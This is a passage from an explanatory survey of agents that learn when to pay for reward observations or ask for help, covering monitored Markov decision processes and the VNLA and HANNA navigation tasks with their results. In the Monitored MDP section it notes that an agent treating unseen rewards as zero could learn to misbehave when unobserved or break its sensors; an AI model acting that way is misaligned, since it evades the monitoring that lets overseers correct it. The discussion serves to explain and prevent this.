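BAMCP++ did best on the random tasks without querying more than First-N, so it seems to have chosen its queries better. With 50 episodes of Early Fork, however, it earned only 66% of the maximum, down from 79% with 30 episodes. The longer run has 250 steps to plan over, but the agent had the same 200,000 simulations. Planning ahead is hard to avoid because the agent loses reward as soon as it queries and recovers it over many later steps. A simulation shows this gain only if it runs long enough and the simulated actions are good enough.

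First-N looks good partly because the rewards in these tasks were about equally noisy, so one value of N suited them all. If some actions had much noisier rewards, the agent would need to query those actions many more times than the rest. The mind-changing cost heuristic came last or close to last in most rows, even though its settings were tuned separately for each type of task because it queried far too much otherwise.

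### When asking doesn't always work

A homeowner who scores a robot's chores may be out when it wants a score. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) extend active reinforcement learning to cases like this. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a sequential task.) They add a monitor, a second process with its own states and actions, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved", and it tries to maximise

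Σ γᵗ (environment reward + monitor reward),

whether it sees the environment reward or not. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent has an "ask" action that always works and brings a monitor reward of −c. In the general case, the agent may have to carry a device, walk to a room with a sensor or wait for the owner to come home.

The agent mustn't treat ⊥ as a reward of zero. If spilling water gives a reward of −10 when the owner is watching and ⊥ when the owner is out, an agent that made this mistake would learn to spill water unobserved, or even to break the sensors.

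Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, show how badly optimism can fail here. Their agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It can see what the coins are worth only after it pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with high value estimates for both coins, so it takes the nearer one. Because it hasn't pushed the button, it doesn't see the reward or lower its estimate, and it takes the small coin in every episode.

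Their solution separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including pressing the button. At step t, it divides log(t) by the smallest count, and if the result exceeds a threshold, it goes to try that least-tried action. Otherwise, it uses what it has learned. With a threshold of 1, an agent at step 1,000 explores if it has tried something only twice (6.9 / 2 = 3.5) but not if it has tried everything at least ten times (6.9 / 10 = 0.7). This guarantees that it eventually learns the best policy, provided that every reward is visible under some circumstances. Unlike Krueger and colleagues' rules, it doesn't weigh the penalty for seeing a reward against the value of the information, so it explores a button with a large penalty as much as one with a small penalty.

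Some rewards may never be visible. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent try repeatedly to see each reward. If it still hasn't seen one after enough attempts, it assumes that reward is as low as possible. Suppose one door leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third, which the agent can never see behind, to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent takes the gold because that has the best guaranteed result, though it may miss the treasure. The method learned faster than the one in *Beyond Optimism* on more than four dozen benchmarks, and it has a bound on how much experience the agent needs.

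All of these agents store their estimates in tables. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) instead uses neural networks, in a simulated room where a robot waters plants. Watering a dry plant earns 1, watering a wet one loses 1, and asking to see the reward subtracts 0.2. The robot trains one network to predict rewards from those it has seen, and learns from the predictions. It soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero kept asking throughout. It counted a successful watering as 0.8 if it asked and 0 if it didn't, so it had reason to keep asking for information it already had.

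In another test, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room and had no way to ask for them elsewhere. It correctly kept watering plants in the right half. But when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti there, which give a reward of -1 when watered, the robot watered them about as often as the plants, even though they looked different. A more cautious version trained 500 reward predictors and planned for the most pessimistic of ten drawn at random. The original robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per episode, though this number varied a great deal between training runs. The cautious version watered that type about 80% less, and watered familiar plants slightly more than the original did.

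### Paying to see the state

An agent can also pay to find out where it is. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the reward is free but observing the next state costs c. Without that observation, the agent guesses the state from what has happened before. Observing the state helps sooner than querying the reward, because an agent that knows its position can choose its very next action correctly.

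Their agent, Amrl-Q, learns separate Q-values for each action with and without a measurement. The designer starts the values for measuring slightly higher, so the agent measures a lot at first. But an action with a measurement earns less reward than the same action without one, so the agent gradually stops measuring. Schulze and Evans had identified this drift as the reason Q-learning fails when rewards are hidden. It does less harm in Amrl-Q because the agent builds a model of where its actions lead while it is still measuring.

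In an 11-state corridor, Amrl-Q had stopped measuring and relied entirely on its own estimates in fewer than 30 episodes. On a simulated frozen lake, it averaged 10.5 measurements per episode, compared with 14.0 for a standard Q-learner that had to measure after every step. However, it took longer routes, at 18.5 steps compared with 14.0.

The agent stops measuring without checking whether its model is good enough. Bellinger and colleagues found that when it stops depends on the starting values. In a corridor where moves sometimes went the wrong way, a starting value of 0.005 made the agent rely on its estimates too soon, so it got lost and took more steps and measurements. On a slippery version of the lake, they had to raise the starting value to 10 to give the model time to settle.

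## VNLA: a fixed budget of help requests in simulated houses

In Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance (VNLA, pronounced "vanilla"), an agent looks for objects in simulated houses and can ask for help. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of requests in advance, so the agent decides only when to use them, whereas an active reinforcement learner decides how many queries to make. The agent receives a short instruction such as "find a towel in the kitchen", which gives the goal but no route. In Room-to-Room, an earlier task in the same simulator, the agent receives step-by-step directions at the start and no help afterwards.

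In one test run, the agent starts in a bathroom facing two towels. It passes them because they are in the wrong room, then gets lost outside the bathroom and asks for help. The helper answers "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". The agent follows this but is still unsure, so it uses its second and last request. The new answer brings it within sight of a kitchen towel, and it goes the rest of the way without help.

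### The houses and the budget

The simulator uses Matterport3D, which contains scans of 90 real buildings. Nguyen and colleagues train the agent in 61 of them, use 11 for development and test it in the other 18. The simulator represents each building as a network of viewpoints less than 5 metres apart. The agent sees only the camera image in front of it and is not given a map or its own position. It can turn the camera left, right, up or down by 30 degrees, move forward to another viewpoint, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 2 metres of the viewpoint nearest to a matching object, even if it is facing away from the object.

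The training set has about 95,000 tasks, and the test sets have about 5,000 in buildings seen in training and another 5,000 in unseen ones. The tasks involve 289 kinds of object and 26 kinds of room. The shortest route for each task takes 5 to 25 actions.

Each answer describes the next four correct actions. In the towel example, the 60-degree turn counts as two actions, and the forward move and the left turn count as one each. One answer may therefore move the agent only one viewpoint closer to its goal.

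The help covers 40% of the time allowed, so for a 20-step task the budget is

B = 0.4 × 20 / 4 = 2 requests.

A 10-step task comes with one request. A 25-step task works out to 2.5 requests, so the agent gets two or three with equal probability. During training, the time allowed is the length of the shortest route. At test time that would reveal how far away the object is, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate the time from training tasks with the same kinds of starting room and goal room. They cap it at 25 steps, so the agent never has more than three requests.

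### Asking between two passes

The agent's two policies are separate neural networks. The navigation network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from step to step. It takes the task text and the camera image as inputs and assigns a probability to each of the six actions. The asking network is much smaller. Its inputs are the camera image, the number of requests left, and the navigation network's probabilities and internal state.

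At every step, the two networks take turns:

1. The navigation network computes tentative probabilities for the six actions.
2. The asking network uses these to decide whether to request help.
3. If it does, and the budget allows, the simulator puts the helper's answer in front of the original task, as in "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left, find a towel in the kitchen".
4. The navigation network runs a second time and computes the final probabilities, from which the agent picks its action.

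The first pass gives the asking network a measure of the navigation network's uncertainty. The second lets the agent use the answer in the same step. Suppose the first pass gives 35% to turning left, 33% to turning right and 32% to going forward. If the agent asks and the answer begins with a right turn, the second pass can put nearly all the probability on turning right.

The answer stays in the text until another replaces it, so the navigation network has to track how much of it the agent has already carried out. When the asking network makes a mistake in training, Nguyen and colleagues correct only that network. In preliminary tests, the agent performed worse when the correction also changed the navigation network.

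### Making the agent follow its help

Both networks learn by imitation. During training, the navigation teacher is a planning program that has the full map and labels each step with the next action on the shortest path. Microsoft's account of the project, *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*, cites the free supply of correct labels as one reason for choosing imitation, since human demonstrations are expensive.

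Help complicates learning from the shortest-path teacher. Suppose the answer is "turn left, go forward" and the agent turns right by mistake. Going forward would now take it away from the goal, so the teacher recommends a different move. The agent may learn to ignore the helper if it learns from the teacher here, but it learns wrong moves if it learns to follow the answer regardless.

Nguyen and colleagues prevent the conflict from arising. For four steps after each request, the training program carries out the teacher's action, whatever the navigation network would have chosen. These are the actions that the answer describes, so the teacher and the helper always agree. During the rest of the episode, the agent acts on its own choices, and the teacher shows it how to recover from its mistakes. The method is called behaviour cloning under interventions. (Behaviour cloning is imitation in which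 the learner never acts on its own choices during training.)

The drawback is that nobody corrects the agent at test time. If it misreads the first part of an answer, it ends up in a situation it never met in training. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but it seems to have done little harm, probably because the helper uses only a handful of fixed phrases. They also trained an agent whose helper takes over for the four steps and carries them out perfectly. That agent succeeded in 34.6% of tasks in unseen buildings, against 34.5% for the standard agent, and both reached 52.1% in seen ones. Differences in success between VNLA agents come mainly from when they ask.

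The agent benefited from the helper's words even when it didn't have to carry them out. When the helper took over without answering in words, success fell to 32.2% in unseen buildings and 51.1% in seen ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the answer gives the agent extra information to learn from.

### The teacher's five rules for asking

A second training teacher labels the steps at which the agent should ask. During training, it also makes the actual requests, and the asking network takes control only at test time. The teacher says "ask" if any of these five rules applies:

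- Off course: the agent is more than 8 metres from the shortest path.
- Confused: the navigation network's tentative probabilities are spread almost evenly over the actions.
- Stuck: the agent has been at the same viewpoint for the last nine steps.
- Leftover budget: the agent has at least as many requests left as steps.
- Overshooting: the agent is at a goal, but the navigation network's preferred action is to go forward.

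The confusion rule uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. With natural logarithms, the entropy of six actions ranges from 0, when one action has all the probability, to ln 6 = 1.79, when all six are equally likely. The agent counts as confused when its entropy is within 1.0 of that maximum, which means above 0.79. An agent split evenly between three actions therefore counts as confused, with an entropy of 1.10, but one split evenly between two does not, because its entropy is only 0.69.

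The agent can check three of the rules itself, because being confused, being stuck and having leftover budget depend only on its own probabilities and history. The off-course and overshooting rules require the map and the goal's location, which only the teacher has, so the asking network has to use the camera image and the navigation network's state to predict whether those two rules apply.

### How much the timing mattered

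Nguyen and colleagues compared the learned asking policy with four others and trained a separate agent for each. Under one of the four, the teacher decided when the agent should ask, even at test time. The table also gives the share of tasks in which the agent ended in the right kind of room, whether or not it reached the object.

| When the agent asks | Success, seen | Success, unseen | Right room, seen | Right room, unseen |
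|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| On the first steps | 40.3% | 20.0% | 59.6% | 30.2% |
| At random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% | 54.6% | 33.7% |
| When the learned policy chooses | 52.1% | 34.5% | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| When the teacher chooses | 52.3% | 35.0% | 65.4% | 44.9% |

Learning when to ask for help beat asking at random by about as much in seen buildings as in unseen ones. Microsoft reports that in unseen buildings it did 38% better than asking at random and 72% better than asking at the start. These are relative gains, equal to 9 and 14 percentage points.

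More than half of the learned policy's requests came in the first fifth of the episode, which is the first four steps of a 20-step task. Asking early is evidently not enough, since the agent that spent its whole budget on the first steps did worse than one that asked at random. One likely reason is that its requests overlapped. Nguyen and colleagues have this agent ask continuously from the start, and their procedure lets an agent ask again while it is still following an answer. Each answer covers four actions, so two requests on consecutive steps cover only five actions between them, compared with eight if they are at least four steps apart. Two randomly chosen steps out of 20 are close enough to overlap only 28% of the time.

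The one advantage of asking at the start was that, in seen buildings, it brought the agent to the right kind of room more often than random asking did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the agent had often passed through that room in training on the way to other objects, and could get there from memory once it started on a familiar route.

The budget also limits what the asking rate can reveal, because an agent can't respond to a harder, unfamiliar house by making more requests. It can make them sooner, and the learned policy did ask earlier in unseen buildings than in seen ones.

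Some of the remaining failures had little to do with asking for help. In about one in ten tasks in unseen buildings, the agent ended in the right kind of room but didn't reach the object. It did well in bathrooms, which are small and similar from house to house, and badly in offices, where many rooms look alike. Its success rate also fell as routes got longer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the agent recognised objects or only found rooms by giving it tasks that named no room, such as "find a towel". In unseen buildings, it succeeded in 41.6% of these tasks, compared with 33.4% for an agent that was trained specifically on such tasks but asked for help at random. The researchers conclude that the first agent had learned to recognise objects. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two agents also differed in when they asked for help, and on the ordinary tasks better timing alone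 raised the success rate by about as much.

### Three simple rules did as well as all five

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with only some of the rules to find out which ones mattered. They also varied how far the agent could stray before the off-course rule applied.

| Rules for asking | Success, seen | Success, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None (never asks) | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Off course by 2 m, overshooting | 30.4% | 8.5% |
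| Off course by 4 m, overshooting | 39.5% | 8.8% |
| Off course by 8 m, overshooting | 30.7% | 5.6% |
| Confused, stuck, leftover budget | 51.9% | 35.5% |
| All five | 52.1% | 34.5% |

The three rules that the agent can check for itself did as well as all five. A few lines of code can apply these three at test time, without an asking network. The learned policy's lead over random asking is therefore good evidence that timing matters, but not that the timing has to be learned.

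The three rules were even ahead by a percentage point in unseen buildings, though this may be chance. The study's margins of error are at most about half a point (exactly zero for the agent that never asks), but they come from testing the same trained agent several times. They don't show how much the result would change if Nguyen and colleagues trained a new agent with the same rules.

The experiment doesn't separate the three rules either, but the timing of the requests suggests that the confusion rule mattered most. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, so its first fifth lasts at most five. The agent can't have been stuck for nine steps by then, and the leftover-budget rule applies only near the end. The overshooting rule doesn't explain requests this early, because every task starts at least five actions from the goal. The agent could be 8 metres off course only if it had gone badly wrong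 at once. So most of the early requests, which are more than half of the total, must come from confusion or from something the network learned to associate with it. VNLA's learned policy probably works much like the confidence threshold Chi and colleagues used.

### Why the rules that need the map transferred badly

In unseen buildings, the agent with only the off-course and overshooting rules did little better than one that never asked, and slightly worse at the 8-metre setting. The problem was clearest at the 4-metre setting, which raised success by 11 points in seen buildings but by only 2 in unseen ones. What the asking network had learned about going astray therefore applied mostly to the houses it had trained in.

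Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that 61 houses are too few for learning what being off course looks like. The Gibson collection had more buildings at the time, but few labelled objects. The second is that the navigation network memorises the training houses. Towards the end of training it rarely goes off course or overshoots in them, so the teacher almost always labels the step "don't ask".

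Suppose the navigation network is off course in 30 of every 100 steps early in training and in 2 of every 100 near the end. By then, an asking network that never asks matches the teacher's decisions 98% of the time. In an unseen house, the navigation network often goes off course again, but the asking network has learned not to ask. Nguyen and Daumé later had the same shortage of examples of when to ask while training their own agent.

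Memorisation affects the confusion rule too, since a network that has memorised a house is seldom uncertain there. But the asking network receives the tentative probabilities directly, so it only has to learn to recognise an even spread, which looks the same in every house. To apply the off-course rule, it would have to recognise from a camera image that it is 8 metres from a route it has never seen.

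Nguyen and colleagues expect the two rules to be more useful with a larger collection of houses, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. The agent whose teacher decided when to ask (last row of the first table) had the map at test time, so it applied all five rules without error. It still succeeded in only 35.0% of tasks in unseen buildings, no more than the agent with the three simple rules. Even perfect knowledge of when the agent was off course seems to have added nothing. By the time the agent was 8 metres from its route, it had probably already been confused and used up its requests. The off-course rule might have prompted more requests if the distance had been shorter or the budget bigger.

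### Imitation as a guard against exploitation

Nguyen and colleagues chose imitation over reinforcement learning because learning from a teacher with full information takes fewer attempts and had led to safer and more robust behaviour in earlier experiments. They also feared that reinforcement learning "may produce exploitative but unintuitive policies", because a reward gives the agent less information about how to behave than a teacher's example does.

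This was only a worry, as they ran no comparison with reinforcement learning. Both imitation and the budget guard against constant asking. Microsoft says the budget is there because the agent would otherwise learn to ask at every step. Singi and colleagues expect this of an agent that learns from reward and is not penalized for asking. Training does not reward VNLA's asking network for requests, so without a budget it would ask about as often as the five rules prescribe.

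An agent trained by imitation can be no better at asking than the rules it copies. Four of the rules trigger a request when the agent shows signs of trouble, and the leftover-budget rule only uses up spare requests. None of them estimates how much an answer would help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead train a robot's asking policy by offline reinforcement learning, using a record of past episodes rather than trial and error. The record includes how helpful earlier human interventions were, and the robot learns to ask when an intervention is likely to help.

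The VNLA experiments also don't show whether the agent came to depend on its helper, because the agent in the "never" row trained without help. To measure dependence, Nguyen and colleagues would have had to remove the helper from an agent trained with one and check whether it scored below 6.4% in unseen buildings.

### A helper that knows everything

VNLA's helper is always available and knows the map, the goal and the agent's exact position. Nguyen and colleagues assume this for simplicity, but point out that a helper only needs to know more than the agent, as a person with common sense and experience of houses would. To give instructions, the helper turns each action into a fixed phrase, merges repeated turns and steps, and joins the phrases with commas.

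*Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (2019) collected more natural help in the same simulator. Pairs of people searched for objects together, one moving through the house and the other answering questions in ordinary English. The person answering could still see the best next steps, which a shortest-path planner computed.

Han, Min and colleagues (2025), in *DialNav*, object to such all-knowing helpers because they make the content of a question irrelevant, since even a vague "help" gets a perfect answer. In their task, the guide knows the house but has to work out where the agent is from the agent's description of its surroundings, so VNLA's bare signal would be useless. Pairs of people doing the task needed an average of only 1.9 questions and answers, close to VNLA's budget, but the average answer was 42 words long. People had good reason to say more at once, because a longer answer covers much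 more of the route and the guide has to make an effort to locate the agent each time.

VNLA's answers are also useful only briefly, since the agent has used each one up after four actions. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAIN* that help tied to the agent's current view or next action may not be useful once the agent reaches another room. Their agent stores what it learns from an answer in its map of the house and its notes on the target, so the information can affect choices much later.

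The least realistic part of VNLA may be the "forward" action. If the next viewpoint on the shortest path is within 30 degrees of the centre of the agent's view, the action takes the agent there, even when another viewpoint is closer to the centre. Otherwise, the agent goes to the viewpoint closest to the centre. Suppose the agent faces a wall with one door 10 degrees to the left and another 20 degrees to the right, and the towel is through the door on the right. An ordinary forward action would take the agent through the door on the left, but VNLA's takes it through the correct one.

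Nguyen and colleagues defined the action this way so that the navigation teacher would never recommend a move that left the shortest path. Every agent in the study therefore gets some directions from the map without asking, including the one that never asks. The comparison between asking policies is still fair, since they all use the same action. But the success rates are probably higher than for a robot that has to choose between the two doors itself, and these directions may also hide some of the moments when such a robot would need to ask.

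## HANNA: learning from hindsight when help was needed

Nguyen and Daumé set their task, HANNA (short for "Help, Anna!"), in the same collection of scanned houses as VNLA, but made help harder to get and use. The agent can ask only when it is close to someone who can help, and the answer is in ordinary English, which it may misunderstand. There is no budget or penalty for requests, so the agent learns to limit them only from the training teacher's examples. The agent also chooses directly among the neighbouring viewpoints, so it no longer gets the hidden directions that VNLA's "forward" action supplied.

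The agent receives a request such as "find a mug", with no room named, and succeeds if it stops within 2 metres of one. The shortest route is about 9 to 32 metres long, and the agent has 50 steps at test time. It trains on about 82,000 tasks in 51 houses. The tests use about 5,000 new tasks in those houses and another 5,000 in 10 unseen ones.

### Bystanders who know a few routes

The helpers are simulated bystanders, each of whom stands at one spot and can describe only the routes that start there. When the agent comes within 2 metres, it can ask for help, which works as follows:

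1. The bystander picks the route that passes closest to the object, and the point on it where the agent should leave.
2. The agent receives written directions for the route and a picture of the view from the leaving point.
3. The agent goes to the start of the route and follows the directions until it decides that its surroundings match the picture.
4. When it leaves the route, it receives a second picture, taken at a spot close to the object, and resumes its search.

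The directions always describe the whole route, even if the agent should leave it partway, so the agent needs both the words and the picture. Nguyen and Daumé compare this to a subway, where passengers ride part of an existing line, get off, and walk or change to another.

The directions come from Room-to-Room, which already had 21,567 of them, written by people. Each house has 211 routes on average, connecting 125 locations. Separate directions from every location to every other would require 125 × 124 = 15,500 texts. Nguyen and Daumé prove that 2N log₂ N texts are enough for N locations, or about 1,740 for 125, if the agent can follow several routes in a row without error. The real houses have far fewer routes than that, and nobody chose their locations for this purpose, but they were enough for most tasks.

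The bystanders know more than real ones would. Their knowledge is limited only in which routes they can describe. They choose a route by its true walking distance to the object, and the second picture may show a place that none of their routes reaches.

### Labelling the episode after it ends

VNLA's teacher decided during the episode whether the agent should ask, mostly from signs that something had already gone wrong. But whether an agent needs help depends on what it would do next. Nguyen and Daumé therefore use a retrospective teacher, which waits until the episode is over and then labels every step at once. It checks three conditions:

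- Lost: the agent never gets closer to its target than it is now.
- Uncertain and wrong: the navigation network spreads its probability over several moves, and the move it ranks highest is not the correct one.
- Not asked here: the agent has not already asked for help at this location.

The label is "ask" if the agent has not asked there before and is either lost or both uncertain and wrong. The target is the nearest place where the agent can find the object, or the place in the picture if the agent has one to match.

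Suppose the agent's distance from its target is 12 metres, then 10, 8, 9, 11 and 10. It counts as lost at 8 and 9 metres because it gets no closer afterwards. It does not count as lost at 11 metres because the next step brings it to 10, even though it had already been at 10 metres four steps earlier. An agent that wanders back and forth can therefore avoid being labelled "lost" part of the time.

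The second condition uses entropy, scaled so that 1 means an even spread over all 37 possible moves, with a threshold of 0.25. An even split between two moves has a scaled entropy of 0.19 and doesn't count as uncertain, while an even split between three has 0.30 and does. VNLA's confusion rule makes the same distinction, but it applies even when the agent's best guess is right, whereas HANNA's teacher can check the guess against the map.

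Nguyen and Daumé prove that the teacher's use of the "lost" condition is optimal in the limited sense that it recommends whichever choice brings the agent closer to its target, if either does. In their proof, if the record shows that the agent later got closer, it didn't need help. Otherwise, asking would either have helped or made no difference, so "ask" is a safe label.

The second case assumes that requests carry no penalty. If they did, the teacher should not recommend a request that makes no difference. The first case has a more serious weakness. The agent makes its own requests during training, so the record may show progress it made with help. If the agent asks at 9 metres and the directions bring it to 3, it got closer, so by the definition it wasn't lost when it asked. Unless it was also uncertain and wrong, the teacher labels a successful request as unnecessary. The teacher sees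 only what happened, not what would have happened without help, and this may be one reason the trained agent asks less often than it should.

### Penalising repeated mistakes

An agent without a map can easily walk in circles. Nguyen and Daumé discourage this by adding a second term to the navigation network's loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −log π(a\*) + α × average of log π(a) over past mistakes.

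Here a\* is the correct move, and the past mistakes are the wrong moves the agent has already made at this location while following the same instruction. The first term is ordinary imitation, which makes the correct move more likely. The second term, weighted by α, makes past mistakes less likely.

For example, suppose the correct move, left, has a probability of 0.3, and right, which the agent has already tried by mistake, has 0.5. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the loss is 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51. If training lowers the probability of right to 0.2, keeps left at 0.3 and gives the difference to other untried moves, the loss falls to 1.20 − 1.61 = −0.41. The network can therefore lower its loss without learning the correct move, and the agent becomes more likely to try something new. Nguyen and Daumé call this a curiosity-encouraging loss.

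Besides learning the "ask" labels, the asking network predicts which of the three conditions hold at each step. For instance, it might predict that the agent is lost, is not both uncertain and wrong, and has not asked here before. Nguyen and Daumé added these predictions to make the network's decisions more accurate and to give people a reason for each request.

### Asking rates and success together

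In the original evaluation, Nguyen and Daumé ran tasks in batches of 32. Whenever one agent began or finished following directions, the program cleared that agent's memory of the current instruction, as intended, but also cleared the other 31 agents' memories. The outcome of a task therefore depended on which other tasks were in its batch. The extra clearing also helped agents get out of loops and raised the success rate by one or two percentage points. In the repeat evaluation, Nguyen and Daumé ran each task alone.

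The table gives success rates from both evaluations, with requests per task in parentheses. In the last row, the navigation teacher takes over whenever the agent is following directions.

| When the agent asks | Seen, original | Seen, repeat | Unseen, original | Unseen, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.2% (0) | 17.2% (0) | 8.1% (0) | 8.1% (0) |
| At random | 82.7% (4.3) | 78.4% (4.1) | 37.1% (6.8) | 36.0% (6.6) |
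| Every five steps | 87.4% (3.4) | 86.6% (3.5) | 34.4% (7.1) | 33.6% (7.1) |
| When the learned policy chooses | 88.4% (2.9) | 86.7% (2.7) | 47.5% (5.8) | 45.4% (4.4) |
| Learned policy, directions followed perfectly | 91.0% (2.5) | 90.2% (2.4) | 83.6% (3.2) | 79.0% (3.0) |

The asking policies rank in the same order in both evaluations, but the learned policy's asking rate changed more than its success. In unseen houses, it made about a quarter fewer requests in the repeat, probably because the program had cleared agents' memories in the original evaluation, leaving them no record of earlier requests. Based on the original figures, the agent seems to ask twice as often in unseen houses as in seen ones, but in the repeat it asks 1.6 times as often.

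The learned policy beat random asking by about 10 percentage points in unseen houses in both evaluations, but some of that lead may not come from the timing of its requests. Training collapsed when Nguyen and Daumé gave the penalty for repeated mistakes its full weight in agents that asked at random or on a schedule, so they halved it for those agents. The learned agent's navigation network was therefore trained more strongly against going in circles. However, a version of the learned agent trained without this penalty still succeeded in 43.1% of tasks (41.9% in the repeat), about 6 points more than random asking, so most of the lead does seem to come from asking at better moments.

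In seen houses, a fixed schedule of asking every five steps did almost as well as the learned policy. The gap was 1 point in the original evaluation and only 0.04 points in the repeat, although the learned policy needed fewer requests. Nguyen and Daumé think the gap is small because success in seen houses depends mainly on what the agent has memorised. The agent still needs help, since it succeeds in only 17.2% of tasks when it never asks. But once it has a picture of its target, it may recognise the place from training, in which case the timing of its request hardly matters.

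An experiment without written directions supports this. When the bystanders gave only pictures, the agent still succeeded in 85.0% of tasks in seen houses (84.3% in the repeat), but its success in unseen houses fell to 31.9% (29.9% in the repeat). The written directions added about 3 percentage points in seen houses and about 16 in unseen ones.

### Asking well and reading badly

The last row of the table above helps separate badly timed requests from misread answers. When the agent follows the directions perfectly, its success rate in unseen houses rises from 47.5% to 83.6%, which removes 36 points of its roughly 53-point shortfall from 100%. In the repeat, the reduction is 34 of 55 points. Misread help therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall in unseen houses. In seen houses, following the directions perfectly adds less than 4 points.

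VNLA's agent could already understand its helper's few fixed phrases, but when people wrote the directions, understanding them became the larger problem. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) later called eliciting useful help the "speaker problem" and using it the "listener problem". It trained the agent to ask for help by reinforcement learning instead of from a teacher's labels.

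Misreading directions also makes the agent ask for help more often, because an agent that takes a wrong turn soon needs help again. In the original evaluation, the agent made 2.9 more requests per task in unseen houses than in seen ones, but only 0.7 more when it followed directions perfectly. In the repeat, following directions perfectly reduced the difference from 1.7 requests to 0.6. Most of the extra requests in unfamiliar houses therefore probably came from the agent's failure to use the previous answer, rather than from unfamiliarity itself.

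A later experiment suggests the same. In *Towards Learning a Generic Agent for Vision-and-Language Navigation via Pre-training*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced only the part of the HANNA system that encodes the bystanders' directions. They first trained their encoder to fill in missing words and predict the next move, using 6.6 million combinations of a view, an instruction and a move. A program had written the instructions in about 98% of these. They compared the encoder with a version trained only to fill in words, and with BERT, a general-purpose language encoder trained only on text.

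| Encoder for the directions | Requests, unseen | Success, unseen | Success, seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on missing words and moves | 6.6 | 52.9% | 83.8% |
| Trained on missing words only | 8.1 | 44.3% | 78.8% |
| BERT, adjusted to the task | 8.3 | 26.4% | 80.8% |
| BERT, unchanged | 11.3 | 24.1% | 57.5% |

In unseen houses, the agents with weaker encoders asked more and succeeded less. Results from seen houses can be misleading. The agent in the third row did nearly as well as the best one in the houses it trained in, but half as well in new ones, probably because it had memorised the training houses and could not read the directions well enough to manage without that knowledge.

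The best encoder beat Nguyen and Daumé's original result by 5.5 points in unseen houses, but it made slightly more requests there (6.6 against 5.8) and did worse in seen houses. A high asking rate therefore doesn't always indicate poor reading, since an agent that can use the answers also has more to gain from asking.

### Moments the agent missed

The asking network predicts the reasons for asking. When it predicted that the agent was lost in an unseen house, it was right 76.9% of the time (its precision), and when it predicted that the agent was uncertain and wrong, it was right 86.6% of the time. But it detected fewer than half of the actual cases of every condition (its recall). If the agent was lost on 100 steps, the network might correctly flag 45 of them, miss 55, and raise about 13 false alarms on other steps.

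Precision and recall here describe the predicted reasons, not the requests, but Nguyen and Daumé also describe the agent's requests as conservative. In unseen houses, it asked for help on about 18% of time steps. HANNA doesn't penalize the unnecessary requests that false alarms cause, but a missed problem may leave the agent wandering until its time runs out, so the network would do better on this task if it raised more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

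The network was worst at recognising whether the agent had already asked for help at its current location. Nguyen and Daumé found this surprising because the condition seems simple. Detecting it requires only remembering earlier requests and recognising a place from the camera images, without any knowledge of the map or the future.

In unseen houses, 21.1% of the agent's requests in the original evaluation came at a location it had already visited during the same task, compared with 10.8% in the repeat evaluation. Both figures may overstate how often the agent repeated a request, because they also count first requests at places it had only walked through before. A repeated request is usually wasted, since the same bystander will normally choose the same route to the same target. It can still help if the agent misread the directions the first time and does better on a second attempt, but the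 teacher's third condition does not account for this.

The penalty for repeated mistakes greatly reduced these requests. Without it, their share was about 40% in both evaluations. The penalty applies only to the navigation network, so it probably works by making the agent return to the same places less often.

To help the agent distinguish a second visit from a first, the system also searches the network's memory for nearly identical earlier situations and subtracts a weighted average of them from the current one. Nguyen and Daumé tested a version without this step in seven other unseen houses used for development. In the repeat evaluation, removing the step lowered success from 45.4% to 38.7% and raised requests from 4.5 to 8.5 per task.

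### A worse navigator that asked more

Nguyen and Daumé also tested the agent without the prediction of reasons, again on the development tasks. The table gives success rates, with requests per task in parentheses.

| Version | Seen, original | Seen, repeat | Unseen, original | Unseen, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts reasons | 87.2% (2.9) | 86.1% (2.7) | 45.6% (5.9) | 45.4% (4.5) |
| Doesn't predict reasons | 72.3% (4.7) | 69.5% (4.7) | 47.9% (7.9) | 45.7% (8.1) |

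The agent that didn't predict reasons was much worse in seen houses but slightly better in unseen ones. It was also more often uncertain and wrong, and it asked more often at places it had already visited.

Nguyen and Daumé attribute this to training the two networks together. As in VNLA, the asking network gets fewer examples of when to ask as the navigation network improves. If the navigation network keeps making mistakes, the asking network gets more of these examples and learns to ask more readily, which is useful in a house where the agent is lost.

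The repeat evaluation weakens the case that this was an advantage. The lead in unseen houses shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.3, while the agent makes 80% more requests. It finishes closer to the object on average (6.6 metres versus 8.2), so the extra help had some effect. But even a small request penalty would make the version that predicts reasons the better choice in both kinds of house.

The experiment also doesn't show that the shortage of examples caused the difference. Without the extra task of predicting reasons, the asking network may have become worse at telling when help was needed, and so asked more. A more direct test would collect the "ask" labels in houses that the navigation network never trains on, where it would keep getting lost however well it had learned to navigate the others. But there are only 51 training houses, so this would leave fewer for learning to navigate.

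## Just Ask: a penalty for every question

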